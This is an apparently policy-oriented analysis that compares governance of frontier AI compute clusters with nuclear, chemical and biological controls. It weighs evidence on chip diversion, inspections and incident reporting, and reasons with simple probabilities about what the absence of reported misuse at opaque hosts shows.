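| Severity and certainty of harm | Extreme and proven | Possibly extreme; little proof from weapons | Severe but local; proven | Break-ins proven; mass deaths only forecast | Less dangerous on present evidence; forecasts not comparable |
| Available defence | Very little | Vaccines and drugs, often late | Masks, suits and antidotes | Repairs to software; little against surveillance by one's own state | Less dangerous than nuclear for cyber attacks; not comparable for surveillance |
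| Inspection record | Decades, with serious gaps | None under the treaty | Since 1997, with serious gaps | None | More dangerous than nuclear or chemical; similar to biology |

The rows are not equally important, so counting them would be misleading. Ease of copying matters little if the thing copied is fairly harmless, and a perfect inspection record would provide little reassurance if one missed case could kill millions.

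#### Harm

The comparison is weakest on harm. Two nuclear weapons killed more than 100,000 people in 1945, and poison gas has killed tens of thousands in war. The worst proven harm from frontier AI is a set of computer break-ins. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could cause comparable harm, but much of it would come from the microbe, and there is still little evidence that models give that much practical help. Surveillance could do grave harm for decades, but comparing it with a death toll would be arbitrary.

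#### Control

The comparison with nuclear technology works much better for control, at least until training ends. Chips are scarce, large sites are visible and inspectors could count the machines. Once a copy of the weights leaves the site, the problem is closer to controlling biological agents, because anyone who has a copy can make more, as with a sample of a pathogen. Controls modelled on nuclear safeguards therefore have to work before the weights spread. An opaque host is a particular problem because it can conceal when a copy leaves, and counting the chips afterwards will not reveal it.

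#### Evidence when governments adopted controls

Most controls on these older technologies came after disasters. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though the IAEA was founded 12 years after the bombings and the NPT took 25. Governments agreed to chemical weapons inspections only after gas had killed soldiers in the First World War and civilians in the 1980s. They accepted the biological weapons treaty without a major modern attack to prompt them, but unlike the nuclear and chemical regimes, it has no inspectors. States may find it easier to sign a precautionary ban than to let foreigners check their compliance, though it is hard to be sure from one case.

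Scientists tried to control nuclear technology before the bomb existed. Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the danger, urged his colleagues to keep their fission research secret. According to Hatz, a 2015 study found that his efforts had limited or ambiguous success. After the war, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. An official in Abu Dhabi or Beijing could raise the same objection to a proposal to keep the largest AI training clusters in the United States.

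Governments that adopted strict controls on clusters now would rely on capability tests, the break-ins of 2026 and forecasts. They would have more evidence than Szilárd had in 1939, when nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction, but much less than the governments that negotiated after Hiroshima.

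## Evidence that would strengthen or weaken the claim

The table lists some observations that would strengthen or weaken the case for each of the four links, and for the assumption that a cluster's location matters. "Open" means that public evidence has not settled the question, not that a thorough search found nothing.

| Link | Observation | Direction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
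| 1. Capability | A host state trains a frontier model without outside partners | Strengthens | Open. The best-documented Gulf model used about an eightieth of Grok 4's training compute; Chinese companies are closer |
| 1. Capability | People with 2026 models do much better at real laboratory work than people without AI | Strengthens; no difference in a large trial would weaken | Open. The randomised laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 |
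| 1. Capability | Downloadable models match the best closed ones within weeks | Weakens | Not so far; the lag on cyber tasks is about four to seven months |
| 2. Change of use | An owner switches a cluster to harmful work and outsiders learn of it only much later | Strengthens | Open, though technically easy |
| 2. Change of use | Monitoring catches disguised training in a working commercial cluster | Weakens | Open. The published trial used at most eight chips at a time |
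| 3. Oversight | Investigators confirm a diversion from a licensed campus | Strengthens | Open for the UAE and Saudi Arabia; documented for a company in Singapore |
| 3. Oversight | Inspectors visit a declared cluster and confirm the declaration | Weakens | Open. US agents visited Megaspeed in 2025, but press accounts give no finding |
| 3. Oversight | An operator in a closed jurisdiction promptly reports a serious incident | Weakens | Partly seen. AWS reported war damage in the Gulf |
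| 3. Oversight | An operator in a closed jurisdiction turns out to have concealed one | Strengthens | Open for AI clusters |
| 4. Harm | An attack by AI systems kills many people or stops essential services for weeks | Strengthens | Open. The proven harm is computer break-ins |
| 4. Harm | Well-defended systems withstand frontier models | Weakens | Partly seen. Irregular saw Astra defeat no fully hardened target |
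| Location | Chips leak from American companies as easily as from foreign ones | Weakens | Partly reported |

A new laboratory trial would be more informative than the last one if it had more participants or easier tasks. To show what a government could gain, it should test trained biologists as well as novices.

### Diversion, inspection and incident reports

One diversion is unusually well documented, though small. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* summarises a Bloomberg investigation into 22 servers with Nvidia's H800 chips. Aperia Cloud Services, an official Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought the servers from Dell, and they reportedly ended up with a company in Shanghai. Bloomberg used documents submitted to the Chinese authorities and checked the serial numbers with a source familiar with the sale. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and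 it is unclear how the servers reached China. At the usual eight chips per server, the case involves 176 chips, about 0.1 per cent of the number in the 200 MW cluster. The case is good evidence that this route exists, but it reveals little about how many chips take it.

We can also infer little from the case about a campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies help to run. If investigators confirmed a diversion there, it would show that the controls had failed but also that somebody had noticed, so the interpretation would depend on who found it and how long it took. Link 3 would look weaker if the American export control officer discovered missing chips within weeks during a routine count, and much stronger if a defector revealed the loss three years later.

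The nearest thing to a relevant inspection took place in Singapore. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025, its agents and the Singaporean authorities checked the company on site and interviewed Alice Huang, then an executive there. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia did so after some of its inspections of shipments were blocked. The blocked inspections are some evidence of diversion, because a company with something to hide is more likely to block them. They are not proof, because an honest company might block an inspection to protect a customer's secrets.

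Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) cites a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. This counts against the assumption that chips are better monitored on American soil. Estimating how much would require knowing what share of chips leaks from each country, and nobody has published that.

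AWS's reports of war damage are weak evidence that operators in closed jurisdictions report incidents, because AWS is an American company and its customers would have noticed the outage anyway. The evidence would be stronger if an Emirati or Chinese operator announced, before the victim noticed, that its AI agents had broken into a foreign network.

### Why silence proves little

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a host is misusing a cluster. Outsiders have a 30 per cent chance of seeing the misuse if it happens and never raise a false alarm. They check the cluster and see no sign of misuse.

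In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such clusters, the hosts misuse 100 and outsiders catch 30 of those. That leaves 970 clusters with no sign of trouble, 70 of which the hosts are misusing. For a cluster with no sign of trouble, the estimate therefore falls from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. If outsiders had a 90 per cent chance of seeing misuse, they would catch 90, leaving 10 misused clusters among 910, and the estimate would fall to about 1 per cent.

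In general, for a starting estimate *p* and a chance *d* of seeing misuse:

estimate after silence = *p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Starting estimate | After silence, if the chance of seeing misuse is 30% | After silence, if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 9% |

When oversight is poor, the absence of reported misuse hardly changes anyone's mind. A person who trusted the host at the start still does, and a person who put the chance of misuse at 50 per cent still thinks it quite likely. Better access would bring their views closer together.

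The chance of being seen has to account for every step between the misuse and the public learning of it. Investigators might notice 90 per cent of cases, but if two-thirds of those stall, the public learns of only 30 per cent. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* describes this kind of obstruction. Four unnamed people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm told CBS that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly halted in 2025, and one of them put the number at 50 or 60. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the allegation of interference "completely false". Sources also told CBS that the department had added no company to its trade blacklist for 18 months before it listed Megaspeed in November 2026.

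Prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Both accounts could be true, since CBS reports that frustrated investigators took some cases to the FBI. If the unnamed sources are right, the lack of official findings before November is poor evidence that few chips were diverted.

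Finding no misuse is stronger evidence against it when several methods have been used, as long as they fail for different reasons. Two independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of detecting misuse, would together catch 51 per cent of it, and if neither found any, the 10 per cent estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. But a host that builds inside a mountain hides the cluster from both satellites and aircraft, so using both would hardly improve on using one.

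Real observers also raise false alarms. Suppose 5 per cent of innocent clusters show the same suspicious sign, such as unexplained power use. Of the 1,000 clusters, observers would then flag 30 misused ones and 45 innocent ones. An alarm would raise the estimated chance that a cluster is being misused from 10 to 40 per cent, which is high enough to justify asking for an inspection but too low to support an accusation.

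### Avoiding a claim that every observation confirms

In the first example, outsiders have a 3 per cent chance of seeing misuse and becoming certain of it, and a 97 per cent chance of seeing nothing and lowering their estimate to about 7 per cent. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 10 per cent, the starting estimate. The weighted average always equals the starting estimate, so anyone who would become more worried after finding something must become less worried after finding nothing, even if only slightly.

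An event at an opaque host supports the claim only if the opposite event would weaken it. This rule is easy to break. An analyst might treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign that the host is hiding something, but dismiss a clean inspection as staged. The same analyst might take a reported accident as proof that clusters are dangerous, and a lack of reports as proof of concealment. Someone who reasons this way learns nothing from inspections or accident reports, because they would reach the same conclusion whatever happened.

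Sceptics can make the same mistake by treating every scandal as proof that oversight works, since the public found out, and every year without one as proof that there was nothing to find.

A clean inspection should lower the estimated probability that the host is misusing the declared site, even for someone who suspects the inspection was staged. It can still be reasonable to suspect that the host moved the work elsewhere, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence, such as missing chips or unexplained electricity demand.

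Analysts also have to fix their definitions in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would forbid training runs above a stated size. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27. The training run for K2-V2, Abu Dhabi's openly documented model, would exceed the 10^24 limit but none of the others. Grok 4's would be legal under the two 10^27 limits. Without an agreed limit, one analyst could conclude that the UAE had already exceeded it while another concluded that nobody had.

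### Judging the sources

#### Secret intelligence

Outsiders usually learn about secret intelligence from officials who choose what to disclose, so they should separate what an agency observed from what officials inferred. MeriTalk cites a CNN report that intercepts indicated an affair between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He later acknowledged the affair. The inference that matters for national security, that Chinese intelligence had recruited her, remains in dispute. American officials disagreed about the evidence, and the Attorney General said investigators had reached no conclusion. China has denied the allegation, and Jensen Huang testified that he did not believe she was a spy.

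#### Reports by companies about themselves

A company's statement is most useful when it goes against the company's interest. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" that chips were being diverted, although Dell had stopped selling to Aperia that February because of concerns about unauthorised diversion, according to Business Today. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This admission deserves more weight than his earlier denial. He also testified that the smuggling happens far down the supply chain and that Nvidia has found no proof against Megaspeed, but those statements need outside support because they protect the company.

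Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, calls the company's controls in Abu Dhabi "the gold standard" and, according to Combs, credits the phrase to the US State Department. He describes physical measures against diversion and separate controls on who can reach the systems, which Core42 designed under an agreement between the two governments. The controls may be excellent, but he would probably praise them whether or not they worked, so his praise is hardly evidence. A published audit comparing the chips on site with the delivery records would be much better evidence.

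#### Official files

Government records can also be wrong. In November a House committee released normally confidential licence records. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. The approved total is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but nobody has published how many of the chips were shipped.

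According to Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms*, the Commerce Department noted for every Nvidia and AMD allocation that there was little risk of diversion. New York Times reporters then visited the offices of two approved buyers and found them empty. This shows that a visit can reveal things a licence file leaves out, though an empty office doesn't prove that anyone diverted chips, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* also covered the empty offices. Because many outlets repeat a single finding, the number of separate investigations is a better measure of the evidence than the number of articles.

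#### Interested parties

Nearly everyone who comments on these cases has something to gain. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Justice and Commerce Departments praised Lutnick's leadership, while the people who accuse him spoke anonymously and may have their own grievances. Lutnick may also have an interest in A201, a data centre under construction in Malaysia. Hindustan Times, citing The New York Times, reports that the company due to run it is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run.

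The UAE had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that UAE officials approached the White House again after the war began, and that the White House denies any conflict of interest over the Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

Almost every source has an interest in the matter, so it is more practical to start with what opponents agree on than to exclude interested sources. For example, Nvidia and the two departments agree that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The dispute is about whether officials should have acted sooner and whether the company broke the law.

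#### Capability tests

A test score is evidence about a model, but for real harm to follow, people must also perform better with the model than without it, complete a whole attack and get past the defences. Each of these steps needs its own evidence, as the gap between the results of the virology exams and the laboratory trial showed. A higher score therefore supports link 1 somewhat but link 4 very little.

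### Dates to watch

Events in the coming months could strengthen or weaken the claim. The Senate Banking Committee expects Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Comments on the remote-access rule are due by 19 January, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies that object may disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers.

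| Date | Event | Would strengthen the claim | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2026 | Lutnick's testimony | Records show that officials dropped strong cases | Records show that investigators followed the leads and found little |
| 17 February 2027 | Licence deadline for data centres serving Chinese companies | Few apply, yet the Chinese companies keep their capacity | Applications match the known capacity, or the companies give it up |
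| End of April 2027 | Latest date for a downloadable model to match Astra's cyber skills, if the usual lag holds | None does, so a frontier cluster gives a longer lead | One does |
| About May 2027 | Brookings completes its series on clusters abroad | It finds seizure or theft likely and hard to prevent | It finds them unlikely or easy to prevent |
| During 2027 | A201 opens in Malaysia | It serves a Chinese company without the licence it needs | It gets a licence with conditions, or serves others |

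Early signs suggest the remote-access rule is having some effect. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot AI cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia's B300 chips. A201 will be a harder test of the rule. The New York Times expects it to supply a Chinese technology company from servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At $30,000 per H100, even $200 million would buy over 6,000 chips, far above the limit of about 750.

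The most closely watched date is 6 April 2027, when the licence-free status of G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS extends it. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that an application for renewal leads to a case-by-case review, which takes account of the applicant's ability to comply and its record. The possible outcomes would show different things:

- **BIS renews the status and publishes its findings on compliance.** This would weaken link 3, particularly if officials had counted the chips and seen a list of remote users.
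- **BIS renews it without giving reasons.** This would show that the alliance is in good shape but reveal almost nothing about how the companies use the chips.
- **G42 becomes an American company.** American investigators with a warrant could then demand its data wherever it is stored. US officials would be able to see more, while the host state would keep its physical power over the site.
- **BIS lets the status lapse.** This would strengthen link 3 only if BIS cited diversion or misuse.

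Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials have indicated that G42 will become a US company, mostly owned by American investors, but June Park doubts that this kind of restructuring is likely. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" G42's offer of data centres beyond the reach of US law.

The decision may also have little to do with security. EnterpriseAM sets out three readings of the deadline: a way out if technology reaches China, leverage in talks about the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, or a step towards an American government stake in G42. Only under the first would the outcome depend mainly on what happens to the chips. If BIS gives no reasons in April, outsiders will be unable to tell which reading was right, so the decision should hardly change their estimates of the risk.
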